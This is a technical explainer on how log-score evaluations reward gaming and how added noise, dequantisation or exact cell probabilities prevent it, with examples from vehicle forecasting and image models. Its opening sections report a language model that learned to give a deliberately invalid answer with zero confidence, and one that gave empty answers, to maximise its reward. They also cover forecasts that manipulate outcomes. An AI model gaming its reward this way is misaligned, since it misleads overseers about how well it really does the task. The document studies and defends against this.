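Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, plus a log score for its stated confidence. If its best answer has a 50% chance of being right and it reports 50%, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it earns nothing for correctness but gets a perfect log score of 0, so its total reward is higher.

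*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the log score with a Brier penalty. The expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², so a more likely answer always has a higher expected reward.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with log score | Expected reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.225 | 0.010 |
| 27% | −0.313 | 0.073 |
| 50% | −0.193 | 0.250 |
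| 65% | 0.003 | 0.423 |
| 80% | 0.300 | 0.640 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A larger bonus for correct answers lowers this threshold, to about 1.8% with a bonus of 5. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite bonus eliminates the problem, because the log score's penalty for a confident error has no limit. If the penalty is bounded, as it is with the Brier score, a large enough bonus eliminates it.

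In a guessing game that tested this incentive, each draw was one of five options with hidden probabilities. The model saw between zero and five draws before predicting the next one. It could also give an invalid answer, "−1", with zero confidence. After training with the Brier penalty, the model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. After training with the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. Its accuracy was 0%, but its calibration error and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00.

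Damani and colleagues designed this game to expose the fault, and its instructions pointed out the exploit. The exploit didn't appear on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages. The model trained with the log score answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version and 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. With accuracy near 60%, many of its answers presumably had less than a 65% chance of being correct, so the incentive existed but training didn't find the exploit. Damani and colleagues think whether the exploit appears depends on the data and the size of the model.

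The Brier score can be gamed if it is the whole reward. When Damani and colleagues further trained a model that already answered well on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. They avoided this by applying the reward only to the part of the output in which the model assesses its answer and states its confidence. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0%, because training no longer affected the choice of answer.

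### Forecasts that influence the outcome

A forecaster can also make an outcome easier to predict by influencing it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy, an early writer on scoring rules, explicitly assumed in 1956 that this couldn't happen. Most later work makes the same assumption.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In their version, a forecast of p leads to an actual chance of

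p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts are honest in the sense that they come true as stated: 10%, 60% and 90%. The log score doesn't treat them equally, and it favours a forecast that isn't honest at all:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | −0.252 |

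A forecaster who cared only about her log score would publish about 97%, which would overstate the danger by more than three points and probably bring down the bank. The score rewards this because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than an uncertain one.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, not just the log score, a forecast can influence the outcome in such a way that the best forecast is dishonest, even if only one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it gives some outcome zero probability. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown in a narrower model of yes-or-no forecasts that proper scores can reward manipulation. He also constructed a simple class of scores that avoids the problem in a model with audits.

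How much this matters depends on the forecaster's influence. Suppose an event would have a 70% chance if she forecast 70%, and every ten points she adds to her forecast raise the chance by one point. Her expected log score is then highest if she reports about 72.1%, which makes the actual chance 70.2%. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic score, with random and often strong influence. The Euclidean distance between the reported and resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. Few real forecasters have that much influence, so this average is a poor guide to ordinary forecasting.

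For yes-or-no questions, an evaluator who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can design a score that makes the forecaster's best report as close to honest as the evaluator wants. But such a score must penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than errors at others. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the score might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee arbitrarily accurate reports.

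A different training procedure can remove the forecaster's incentive to move the outcome. The developer treats the outcome's current probability as fixed, finds the forecast that scores best against it, publishes that forecast and repeats. In the bank example, forecasts that start at 50% fall to 10%, while forecasts that start at 70% rise to 90%. The final forecast is honest in both cases, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

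## Adding noise of known size to the test data

An evaluator can stop models from earning unlimited scores by adding a small random number to each test outcome and scoring the models on the result, which they can't predict exactly. Because she chose the distribution of the random numbers, she knows how hard they are to predict, and this puts a known ceiling on every model's expected log score.

### Where the ceiling comes from

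Write y for a recorded outcome, η for the noise and y′ = y + η for the noisy outcome. The evaluator draws η independently of y and of everything the models know. If p′ is the distribution of the noisy outcomes and q is a forecast, then

H(p′,q) ≥ H(p′) ≥ H(η).

The first inequality is the propriety result that no forecast of the noisy outcomes can score better on average than their true distribution. That result failed for a constant because a constant has no density, but adding smooth noise gives it one, so the result applies here.

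For the second inequality, suppose someone tells the forecaster the recorded value y before she forecasts y′. The hint can't increase her uncertainty on average, so her remaining uncertainty is at most H(p′). Once she knows y, only the noise η is left to predict. Adding a known number to η shifts its distribution without changing its shape, so her remaining uncertainty is exactly H(η).

With the signs reversed, the expected log score can never exceed −H(η). If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the ceiling is

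−H(η) = −½ ln(2πτ²) − ½ = −1.419 − ln τ.

The ceiling applies to forecasts of any shape, including a wide curve with a thin spike in it. With several variables, the evaluator adds independent noise to each one, and the ceiling on the joint score is the sum of the individual ceilings.

The evaluator has to add the noise after all other processing, or an exact relation like the one among the 64 pixels can remain in the data. She also has to keep the random draws secret, because a contestant who could reproduce them would know the noisy outcomes exactly and could use spikes again.

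### The constant variable again

Take a variable that is always 0 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ceiling is −1.419 + 2.303, or 0.884 nats. The noise is now the typical error, so a bell curve centred on 0 with width σ has an expected score of

−½ ln(2πσ²) − 0.01/(2σ²).

| Width σ | Score without noise | Expected score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.919 | −0.924 |
| 0.2 | 0.690 | 0.565 |
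| 0.1 | 1.384 | 0.884 |
| 0.05 | 2.077 | 0.077 |
| 0.01 | 3.686 | −46.314 |
| 0.0001 | 8.291 | −499,992 |

The best width is now 0.1, the size of the noise, and a forecaster who narrows her curve further lowers her expected score. A curve of width 0.0001 still beats the ceiling about once in 325 draws, when the noise falls within 0.0004 of zero, but by at most 7.4 nats. On the other draws, it loses an average of half a million nats.

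### Noise in vehicle forecasting

In *R2P2*, Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018) used this defence for forecasts of a car's path. They noted that the log score has no upper limit if the recorded paths obey an exact relation, such as a fixed difference between a car's first two positions. They therefore added noise with a variance of 0.001 to both the training and the test paths. With positions in metres, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3 centimetres, and the highest possible expected score is 2.035 nats per coordinate.

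Their best model averaged 70.2 nats per path on a dataset they collected in northern California and 67.7 on KITTI, a public driving dataset. A baseline that predicted a single bell curve at each step averaged −1.6 and −1.9, respectively. These scores are totals over whole paths, so they depend on the number of positions in a path. The researchers would have preferred to subtract the entropy of the data, leaving the KL divergence, but that entropy is unknown.

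A year later, Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues (2019), in *PRECOG*, subtracted the entropy of the noise instead, which they did know. They forecast several vehicles at once and reported

extra nats = [H(p′,q) − H(η)] / (number of predicted coordinates).

Fewer extra nats are better, and the minimum is zero. The added noise had a variance of 0.01 square metres, or a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so the ceiling on the average log score is 0.884 per coordinate, as for the constant above. A model with 1 extra nat therefore averages a log score of −0.116 per coordinate.

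The paper tests its model, ESP, on street scenes from nuScenes and on CARLA, a driving simulator. One baseline extends R2P2 to several vehicles but does not let them react to each other's future moves. Another, KDE, smooths the recorded paths into a density and ignores the scene.

| Model | CARLA, 2 vehicles | CARLA, 5 vehicles | nuScenes, 2 vehicles | nuScenes, 5 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
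| KDE | 8.179 | 5.116 | 3.760 | 4.615 |
| Extended R2P2 | 0.577 | 0.620 | 0.951 | 1.050 |
| ESP | 0.550 | 0.592 | 0.933 | 1.082 |
| ESP without laser scans | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.920 | 1.107 |
| ESP for varying numbers of vehicles | 0.537 | 0.496 | 0.980 | 1.029 |

Some version of ESP has the best score in every column, but most of the gaps between ESP and the extended R2P2 are small. The paper's claim that access to the scene improved the forecasts in every case is true for its distance measure but not for extra nats. On nuScenes with two, three or four vehicles, ESP scored slightly better on extra nats without the laser scans.

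### What zero extra nats would mean

A model would score zero only if it forecast the noisy data perfectly and if the original paths were completely predictable from what it had seen. Real drivers may brake or turn, so even the perfect forecast scores above zero. If an outcome follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best possible result is

½ ln(1 + s²/τ²)

extra nats. With noise of 0.1 metres, that is 0.347 if s is also 0.1, 0.805 if s is 0.2, and 2.308 if s is 1. For outcomes with other distributions, the formula gives a lower limit, with s now the standard deviation of a bell curve that has the same entropy. This follows from the entropy power inequality, a standard result about sums of independent variables that *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) also uses to compare expected log-likelihoods.

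The distance from zero therefore depends on both the model's errors and the difficulty of the task. Real traffic may be harder to predict than simulated traffic, so ESP's higher figures on nuScenes aren't evidence that it could have forecast real traffic better.

The log score of a path is the sum of the scores for each position given the earlier ones, so it mostly measures how well a model predicts the next fraction of a second. This makes the figures easy to misread as a measure of long-range accuracy. When Rhinehart and colleagues doubled the horizon in CARLA from two seconds to four, extra nats fell from 0.509 to 0.492, while the average squared error of the best of 12 sampled futures rose from 0.447 to 2.500.

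The noise also makes those short steps harder to predict. ESP starts from the position a vehicle would reach by keeping its last velocity, which is twice the last position minus the one before, and then adds a learned correction. If those two positions and the one being predicted all contain independent noise, the error of this guess has a variance of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times that of the noise. Even for a car that keeps a constant velocity, the guess alone would result in ½ ln 6, or 0.896, extra nats per coordinate. A correction that uses more of the earlier positions can recover some of this. But part of a score near 1 may come from the added noise obscuring the recent positions, rather than from uncertainty about what the driver will do.

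Dividing by the number of coordinates can also hide important mistakes. In a made-up example in *PRECOG*, a human driver turns left across a robot car's path half the time, and the robot should give way when that happens. The extended R2P2 generated futures in which the cars crashed half the time, while ESP's robot gave way. Yet the two models had about the same likelihood on the training data. A model that captures each car's two possible paths but treats the cars as independent scores only ln 2, or 0.693 nats, worse on the whole scene. Divided over 80 coordinates, that is 0.009 nats per coordinate, about the size of one standard error in the two-vehicle nuScenes results.

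Extra nats do not seem to have become a standard measure, though this is based on a small sample of five papers. *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) reported the ordinary negative log-likelihood of the recorded path. *GC-GAT* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reported distances and miss rates, and *GC-GAT* also reported how often predicted paths left the road. Knoche and colleagues trained their 2026 model on log scores but tested it by converting each forecast distribution into six paths suited to the benchmark's own measure.

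### Models that don't expect the noise

Adding noise only to the test data penalises models for variation that was not in their training data. If a forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, noise with standard deviation τ lowers its expected score by τ²/(2σ²). With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.005 nats when σ is 1 and 12.5 nats when σ is 0.02. Narrow forecasts therefore lose the most, even if they were well calibrated for the original data.

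Suppose one forecaster's typical error is 0.02 and another's is 0.1, and both state their widths correctly. The evaluator adds noise of 0.1.

| | Typical error 0.02 | Typical error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2.493 | 0.884 |
| Noise, forecasts unchanged | −10.007 | 0.384 |
| Noise, forecasts adjusted for it | 0.864 | 0.537 |

Without an adjustment, the less accurate forecaster wins by more than 10 nats. The evaluator can prevent this by announcing the size of the noise before the contest, so that developers can widen their forecasts, or by giving them training data with the same noise, as in R2P2. *PRECOG* reports a related test, in which the vehicles' past positions contained errors. A model trained with such errors was much less sensitive to them than one trained without them, and it did better even when the test positions were exact. Because that noise was in the inputs, the test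 doesn't show how much noisy outcomes would lower an unprepared model's score.

A model trained on noisy paths learns to reproduce the noise. If the errors at each step are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction, the change between two successive positions of a parked car has a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres in each direction. At ten positions per second, the car appears to jitter at about 1.4 metres per second. Anyone who wants realistic paths from such a model has to remove the noise.

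The evaluator can instead leave the models unchanged and blur each forecast with the same noise before scoring it. For normal distributions and mixtures of them, she adds τ² to every variance. The last row of the table shows that the more accurate forecaster is then ahead again. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score, because a forecast that matches the true distribution still matches it after the same noise is added to both. Constants no longer cause trouble either. A forecaster who is certain of a constant can report a point mass, which blurring turns into a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and its average score is exactly the ceiling.

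The evaluator has to add the noise to the outcomes as well as to the forecasts. If she blurred only the forecasts, a forecaster with a typical error of s would do best to report a variance of s² − τ², because the blurring would add τ² back. *PRANK* (2020), a model that predicts a vehicle's path by choosing from a set of recorded ones, does blur only its forecasts, but its blur represents uncertainty that is already in the data, because the right path may be missing from the set and the perception system that recorded the paths makes errors.

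Blurring is harder for models without a simple formula for the blurred density. The evaluator could subtract many random draws of noise from the noisy outcome and average the forecast density at the resulting points. But if the forecast contains a very thin spike, almost none of these points will land on it, and the estimate will be poor. It is easier to train such models on noisy data.

### How the size of the noise affects the ranking

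Rhinehart worked on three papers that added noise of different sizes. *R2P2* used 0.001, and *PRECOG* used 0.01 without giving a reason for that size. In the third, Guan and colleagues forecast people's movements in kitchens and added noise of 0.0001 in training. If all three figures are variances, the ceilings are 2.035, 0.884 and 3.186 nats per coordinate respectively, so comparing scores between the papers is not very informative.

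A known ceiling also lets readers check how someone computed a score. Guan and colleagues' best models averaged about 299 nats over 75 coordinates. If the test paths had contained noise with a variance of 0.0001, no model could have averaged more than 239 nats, so they apparently tested on paths without that noise. Their noise has no clear physical size, because they estimated positions from head-mounted video and had to guess the scale.

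The size of the noise can change which model scores higher. In the earlier ten-variable comparison, Model B scored 1.020 nats higher than the generally better Model A because of its spike on a constant. If the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all ten variables and leaves the forecasts unchanged, Model A averages −11.932 and Model B about −500,010. If she also blurs the forecasts, the results depend on the noise as follows.

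| Noise τ | Model B's lead on the constant | Model A's lead on the other nine | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 5.852 | A by 5.756 |
| 0.01 | 1.813 | 5.887 | A by 4.075 |
| 0.001 | 4.105 | 5.888 | A by 1.782 |
| 0.0001 | 6.311 | 5.888 | B by 0.424 |

Noise limits the reward for a spike, but very small noise sets the limit so high that one easy variable can still outweigh the rest. Model B therefore still wins when the noise is below about 0.00016.

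Too much noise hides differences in skill. Suppose two calibrated forecasters have typical errors of 0.05 and 0.1 metres. Without noise, the better one leads by ln 2, or 0.693 nats per outcome. Once the evaluator has adjusted the forecasts for the noise, the lead is 0.679 with noise of 0.01 metres, 0.235 with noise of 0.1 metres, and 0.004 with noise of 1 metre. With 1 metre of noise, the evaluator would need a much larger test set to tell the forecasters apart.

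Random draws also make the scores less precise. For a forecaster who knows the constant and states the width of the noise, the noise alone makes the score on a single draw vary with a standard deviation of 0.707 nats. The mean score over 100 cases then has a standard error of 0.07, nearly as large as Model B's lead on the constant in the first row of the table. The problem disappears on a large test set. CARLA's 7,567 test scenes with five vehicles contain about 1.5 million coordinates, so the standard error is 0.0006 per coordinate.

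An evaluator with a small test set should at least use the same draws for every model, so that part of the luck cancels. She can also average each score over many draws. For a bell-curve forecast with centre m and width σ, she doesn't need to draw any noise at all, because the average over every possible draw is

−½ ln(2πσ²) − [(y − m)² + τ²]/(2σ²).

If she is blurring the forecasts, σ here is the width after blurring.

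### Choosing the size

A sensible rule is to set τ to the standard deviation of the measurement error or to the smallest error that matters to users of the forecast, whichever is larger. A forecaster can't show that she is more precise than the instrument that recorded the outcomes, so a τ below the measurement error lets forecasters compete over meaningless digits. If users don't care about errors below some larger size, there is little reason to reward forecasters for reducing them further.

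With this choice, a calibrated forecaster whose typical error equals τ scores 0.347 nats below the ceiling, which is the most she could gain from perfect knowledge. If her typical error is a third of τ, the gap is only 0.053 nats. For example, if a thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.2°C and users care about differences of half a degree, the evaluator would set τ to 0.5°C, and the ceiling would be −0.726. If users needed a tenth of a degree, the evaluator would have to set τ to 0.2°C and accept that she can't use these records to test forecasts to that precision.

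Each variable needs its own noise size τ, in its own units, since noise of 0.1 is large for a length in kilometres but negligible for the same length in millimetres. The evaluator should fix these sizes before she sees any scores. She can then repeat the comparison with every τ halved, and again with every τ doubled. If the winner changes, she should publish each ranking with the sizes that produced it.

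## Uniform noise for rounded data

Most digital images store each brightness as an 8-bit whole number, from 0 to 255. Uria and colleagues called putting a spike of density on each of these numbers a "cheating" solution. To prevent it, they added a random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to every pixel in their photographs. A recorded 128 could then become anything from 128 to 129. Researchers call this dequantisation.

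Uniform noise of width 1 has an entropy of ln 1, or 0, so the general bound for noisy outcomes puts the ceiling at 0 nats per pixel. Unlike bell-curve noise, uniform noise never moves a value out of its cell, the interval from one whole number to the next, so rounding down recovers the original. We can therefore also use a score on the noisy data to learn about the original whole numbers.

### From a density to a probability

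Theis and colleagues worked out the connection. Write P(x) for the true probability that a pixel has the recorded value x, q for the model's density and u for the noise. Then

expected score on noisy data = Σ P(x) ∫ ln q(x + u) du

≤ Σ P(x) ln ∫ q(x + u) du

= Σ P(x) ln Q(x),

where each integral runs over u from 0 to 1.

The first line averages the log density over every position in the cell where the noise could put the pixel. The second line takes the average before the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, this never lowers the result, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. For example, if the density is 1.5 over half the cell and 0.5 over the other half, the average of the logarithms is −0.144, but the logarithm of the average is ln 1 = 0.

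The third line writes the integral as Q(x), the area under the density across the cell. This is the probability that the model gives to the recorded value x, so it can't exceed 1 and its logarithm can't exceed 0. The last line is therefore an ordinary log score for a discrete forecast. By the propriety result it is at most −H(P), so its upper limit is below 0 for a pixel that is hard to predict.

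The noise does not lower a perfect forecaster's score. If her density is constant across each cell and equal to P(x), the average of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the average, and she scores exactly −H(P). For a whole image, the evaluator adds separate noise to each pixel, and Q is then the probability of the exact image.

The noise must be as wide as the rounding interval. Temperatures recorded in tenths of a degree need noise of width 0.1, which limits the average log score to ln 10, or 2.303, when density is measured per degree. With noise only 0.01 wide, the limit would be 4.605, and a model could raise its score by concentrating its density in the small part of each rounding interval that the noise reaches.

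### Two pixels worked through

Take a pixel that is always 128. After the noise, it is equally likely to be anywhere from 128 to 129. A flat density of 1 over that cell scores 0, the maximum. A bell curve centred on 128.5 with standard deviation σ has an expected score of

−½ ln(2πσ²) − 1/(24σ²),

because the noise has a variance of 1/12.

| Forecast | Expected score with noise | Log probability of 128 |
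|---|---|---|
| Flat across the cell | 0 | 0 |
| Bell curve, σ = 1 | −0.961 | −0.960 |
| Bell curve, σ = 0.289 | −0.176 | −0.087 |
| Bell curve, σ = 0.1 | −2.783 | 0.000 |
| Bell curve, σ = 0.001 | −41,661 | 0.000 |

The best bell curve has the same standard deviation as the noise, 0.289. Spikes now score very badly, even though the last two forecasts give 128 nearly all the probability and are excellent forecasts of the recorded value.

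If a pixel is equally likely to be 100 or 200, then with noise no model can have an expected score above ln ½, or about −0.693, however narrow its spikes.

| Weights on 100 and 200 | Shape within each cell | Expected score with noise | Expected log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | flat | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 50% and 50% | bell curve, σ = 0.289 | −0.870 | −0.780 |
| 50% and 50% | bell curve, σ = 0.1 | −3.476 | −0.693 |
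| 80% and 20% | flat | −0.916 | −0.916 |

Adding noise removes the unlimited reward, but it can still produce the wrong ranking. The fourth forecaster scores 2.56 nats higher than the third on the noisy data, even though the third has the right odds and the fourth doesn't. The gap comes from a difference in shape that has no bearing on the recorded values.

### Bits per dimension

With base-2 logarithms, the negated discrete score is the average length in bits of an efficient code for the data. The noisy score is never higher than the discrete score on average, so negating it gives an upper bound on that code length.

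Researchers divide the bound by the number of values in the image and report bits per dimension. Lower scores are better, and a model that assigns equal probability to all 256 levels gets 8. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 dimensions per image. A model that achieves 3.12 bits per dimension could therefore compress an image from 24,576 bits to about 9,585.

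Small differences in this figure mean large differences in probability. An improvement of 0.01 bits per dimension is 30.7 bits per image, which means giving the exact image about 1.8 billion times as much probability, as a geometric average. But a model can have serious faults that hardly affect the figure. Theis and colleagues describe a blend that draws from a good model 1% of the time and from a bad one, such as pure static, the other 99%. The blend's density is at least 1% of the good model's, so it loses at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, per image. For CIFAR-10 that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, which is lost when researchers round to two decimal places.

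The evaluator also has to correct the score for any rescaling of the data. Dividing the pixels by 256 shifts the score by 8 bits per dimension, but scaling them to run from −1 to 1 shifts it by 7, so confusing the two changes the result by 1 bit per dimension.

### Noise that fits the model

Dividing q(x + u) by Q(x) gives the model's distribution within a cell. The gap between the two scores is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to this one, so it is zero only if the model's density is constant across the cell.

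Ho, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Flow++* that data with uniform noise added is unnatural for neural networks to model. They worked with flow models, which turn data into bell-curve noise through a chain of reversible steps and calculate the density with the change-of-variables formula. These models produce smooth densities, but uniform noise rewards them for densities shaped like boxes, with flat tops and vertical sides.

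Their solution, variational dequantisation, lets a second network choose the distribution of the noise for each image. If r(u|x) is the density of that noise, then for each recorded x

ln Q(x) ≥ ∫ r(u|x) [ln q(x + u) − ln r(u|x)] du.

The bound follows from multiplying and dividing by r inside the integral for Q and then applying Jensen's inequality again. Uniform noise is the special case in which r is 1 everywhere in the cell, so the second logarithm is zero. For any r, the gap is the KL divergence from r to the model's distribution within the cell, so it is zero when the noise has that same distribution. In the constant-pixel example, the bell curve with σ = 0.1 scored −2.783 with uniform noise. If the noise follows the same bell curve, cut off at the edges of the cell, the forecast scores 0.000, which is its true log probability.

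Ho and colleagues trained the model and the noise network together. After 400 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, their model scored 3.165 bits per dimension, compared with 3.292 for a model of similar size trained with uniform noise. The difference is about 390 bits per image, though it may have changed with more training, since neither model had finished. The learned noise also reduced the gap between training and test results from about 0.06 to 0.02 bits per dimension.

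An improvement like this can come from a tighter bound or from a better model. Figures from Hoogeboom and colleagues help separate the two. They calculated the bound for flow models on CIFAR-10, then estimated the true discrete score more closely by averaging the ratio q/r over 256 draws of noise before taking the logarithm. They also tested a version of the images with only 32 brightness levels.

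| Brightness levels | Noise | Bound | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | uniform | 3.29 | 3.26 |
| 256 | learned | 3.16 | 3.14 |
| 32 | uniform | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| 32 | learned | 1.41 | 1.39 |

With 256 levels, learned noise improved the bound by 0.13 and the closer estimate by 0.12. Nearly all the gain therefore seems to come from a better model, which no longer has to fit box-shaped regions of uniform density, rather than from a tighter bound. This split is approximate because the closer estimate is also a bound. The gain is larger with 32 levels, where each cell covers more of the brightness range.

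Learned noise can't repair a model that has the wrong structure. In a small test by Hoogeboom and colleagues, two black-or-white pixels always had opposite colours, with both arrangements equally likely, so a perfect model would need 1 bit for the pair. A model that treated the pixels as independent needed 2.51 bits with uniform noise and 2.01 with learned noise. The minimum for such a model is 2 bits, because each pixel is equally likely to be black or white and so requires 1 bit on its own. A bell curve that could represent the link between the pixels improved from 1.91 bits with uniform noise to 1.08 with learned noise.

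### Why the correction term matters

The term −ln r(u|x) penalizes any concentration of the noise. Without it, the noise network could move all the noise in a cell to almost the same point, and the model could put a spike of density there.

For the pixel that is always 128, suppose the noise follows a bell curve centered in the middle of the cell with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the model's density has the same shape. The average log density is 5.489. The correction is the entropy of the noise, −5.489, so the total is 0. Making both curves ten times narrower adds 2.303 to the average log density and subtracts the same amount from the correction. If an evaluator left out the correction, the score would rise without limit as the curves narrowed, just as it did with no noise. Hoogeboom and colleagues write that this entropy term keeps the noise from collapsing to a single point.

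The noise must also keep each value inside its own cell. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 128 or 129, and a contestant adds noise that is uniform from 0 to 1 for the first value and from −1 to 0 for the second. Both values are then spread evenly between 128 and 129. A model with a density of 1 there would score 0, although the best honest expected score is −0.693. An evaluator who lets contestants choose their own noise should check both the correction and the range.

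### Diffusion models and mismatched noise

Diffusion models, widely used to generate images, learn to undo Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Their designers can convert them into a kind of flow to calculate the density of an image. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) still describes dequantisation as standard practice for such calculations, but the usual uniform noise suits these models badly.

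Training calculations become unstable as the noise approaches zero, so developers stop at a small positive amount. The model therefore learns a distribution with a narrow Gaussian hump around each recorded value, but evaluators test it on data with noise spread evenly across the cell. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs*, replaced the uniform test noise with Gaussian noise like that used in training, cut off at the edges of the cell. They set the noise level so that each edge lies three standard deviations from the centre, which means the cutoff removes hardly any of the noise.

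For a constant pixel, a model that had learned such a hump perfectly would get 0.90 bits with uniform noise and 0.004 bits with the matching noise. The difference was much smaller for real models, presumably because they had not learned such sharply separated humps.

Changing the test noise does not require retraining. Zheng and colleagues retrained an earlier model called VDM and compared it with their own on CIFAR-10:

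| Model | Bits per dimension, uniform noise | Bits per dimension, matching noise |
|---|---|---|
| VDM | 2.78 | 2.64 |
| Zheng and colleagues' model | 2.74 | 2.60 |

The new model is better by 0.04 under either procedure, but changing the procedure shifts the scores by 0.14. Someone who compared VDM's 2.64 with the new model's 2.74 without noticing that the test noise differed would pick the wrong model.

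Averaging the ratio q/r over several draws before taking the logarithm tightens the bound, which approaches the true discrete score as the number of draws grows. Zheng and colleagues tried 1 and 20 draws on two versions of their model, which mix noise into the images on different schedules. They also tested full Gaussian noise without the cut. Because that noise can push a value out of its cell, they added a term for the probability of recovering the original pixels from the noisy ones.

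| Test noise | Draws | Variance-preserving schedule | Straight-path schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 2.74 | 2.81 |
| Uniform | 20 | 2.71 | 2.78 |
| Gaussian, with recovery term | 1 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| Gaussian, with recovery term | 20 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Gaussian, cut at the cell's edges | 1 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Gaussian, cut at the cell's edges | 20 | 2.57 | 2.56 |

The straight-path model's result ranges from 2.81 to 2.56 with no change to the model. It is clearly behind with uniform noise and very slightly ahead in the last row.

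Published comparisons often mix such procedures. Ho and colleagues reported 3.08 for Flow++ on CIFAR-10 using 16,384 draws, but a single draw gives 3.12. Their ImageNet results were worse by 0.01 on a different graphics card. In *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) reported 2.83 for a diffusion model with learned noise. Zheng and colleagues list the same method at 2.90 without learned noise, and Shen and colleagues list it at 2.80.

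The name ImageNet-32 can mislead because it refers to two versions of a collection of photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The newer version is easier because its makers smoothed the images when shrinking them. Zheng and colleagues' variance-preserving model scores 3.43 on the newer version and 3.70 on the older. In one comparison, Shen and colleagues set their own model's 3.01 on the newer version beside VDM's 3.72 on the older.

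Shen and colleagues' 3.01 also depends on a new bound they derived for the negative log-likelihood. They remove the mismatch by using the same kind of noise in training and testing. With Gaussian noise on ImageNet-32, their bound gives about 3.01, but the ELBO, which diffusion researchers normally use, gives 3.53. Measured by the ELBO, the model would be worse than Zheng and colleagues', which scored 3.43.

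Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the ELBO's assumption that the pixels are independent once the slightly noisy image is known. This can explain a large gap only if the noise leaves real doubt about the original pixel values. Their derivation drops a remainder that they argue is negligible when the starting noise is small, so their bound is less secure as a limit on code length. On CIFAR-10, the ELBO gave 2.69 bits per dimension, their bound gave 2.50, and images they compressed with the model took 2.57. The compression figure is the easiest to trust, since lossless compression has to preserve every pixel.

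### Calculating the probability directly

Evaluators don't need noise if they can calculate Q(x) itself. For a bell-curve forecast with centre m and width σ, it is

Q(x) = Φ((x + 1 − m)/σ) − Φ((x − m)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the recorder rounded to the nearest whole number instead of rounding down, the cell runs from x − ½ to x + ½. For a blend of bell curves, the evaluator averages their cell probabilities using the same weights. On a scale that ends at 0 and 255, she can assign the tails beyond the ends to the first and last values so that no probability goes missing.

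The result is an ordinary log score for a discrete forecast, with no gap and no variation from random draws. It also scores spikes fairly. If the broken sensor in the earlier ten-variable comparison records whole numbers, Models A and B both score practically 0 on it, so Model A wins by its lead of 5.888 nats on the other nine variables. Model A would also win with uniform noise centred on 0, but by more than four million nats, because nearly every noisy value falls outside Model B's narrow curve.

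The method also works for some models of many variables. If a model predicts each pixel from the recorded values of those before it, as the network built by Uria and colleagues can, the evaluator can calculate the probability of each pixel's cell and add the logarithms. A flow model is harder to score this way because it gives the density of a whole image at one point, while Q requires the integral over a cell with 3,072 dimensions. Checking two points along each dimension would take about 10⁹²⁵ evaluations. Hoogeboom and colleagues call learning through this integral infeasible, especially in high dimensions, so such models need noise and a bound.

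Both methods depend on knowing how the recorder rounded the data. Suppose a thermometer reads in tenths of a degree, but the evaluator uses cells a thousandth of a degree wide because the file has three decimal places. A forecaster who notices the pattern can put all her probability into one cell in every hundred. She gains ln 100, or 4.605 nats, per reading over an equally skilled rival who spreads his probability smoothly. This gain is finite but large enough to decide most comparisons. Before choosing a width, the evaluator should look at the gaps between distinct recorded values and undo any unit conversion that has hidden the original steps.

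## Removing, equalising or capping the easy predictions

An evaluator can also target only the outcomes that earn enormous scores. She can delete them, give every model the same forecast for them, or cap the score any forecast can earn.

### How researchers cleaned the tabular benchmarks

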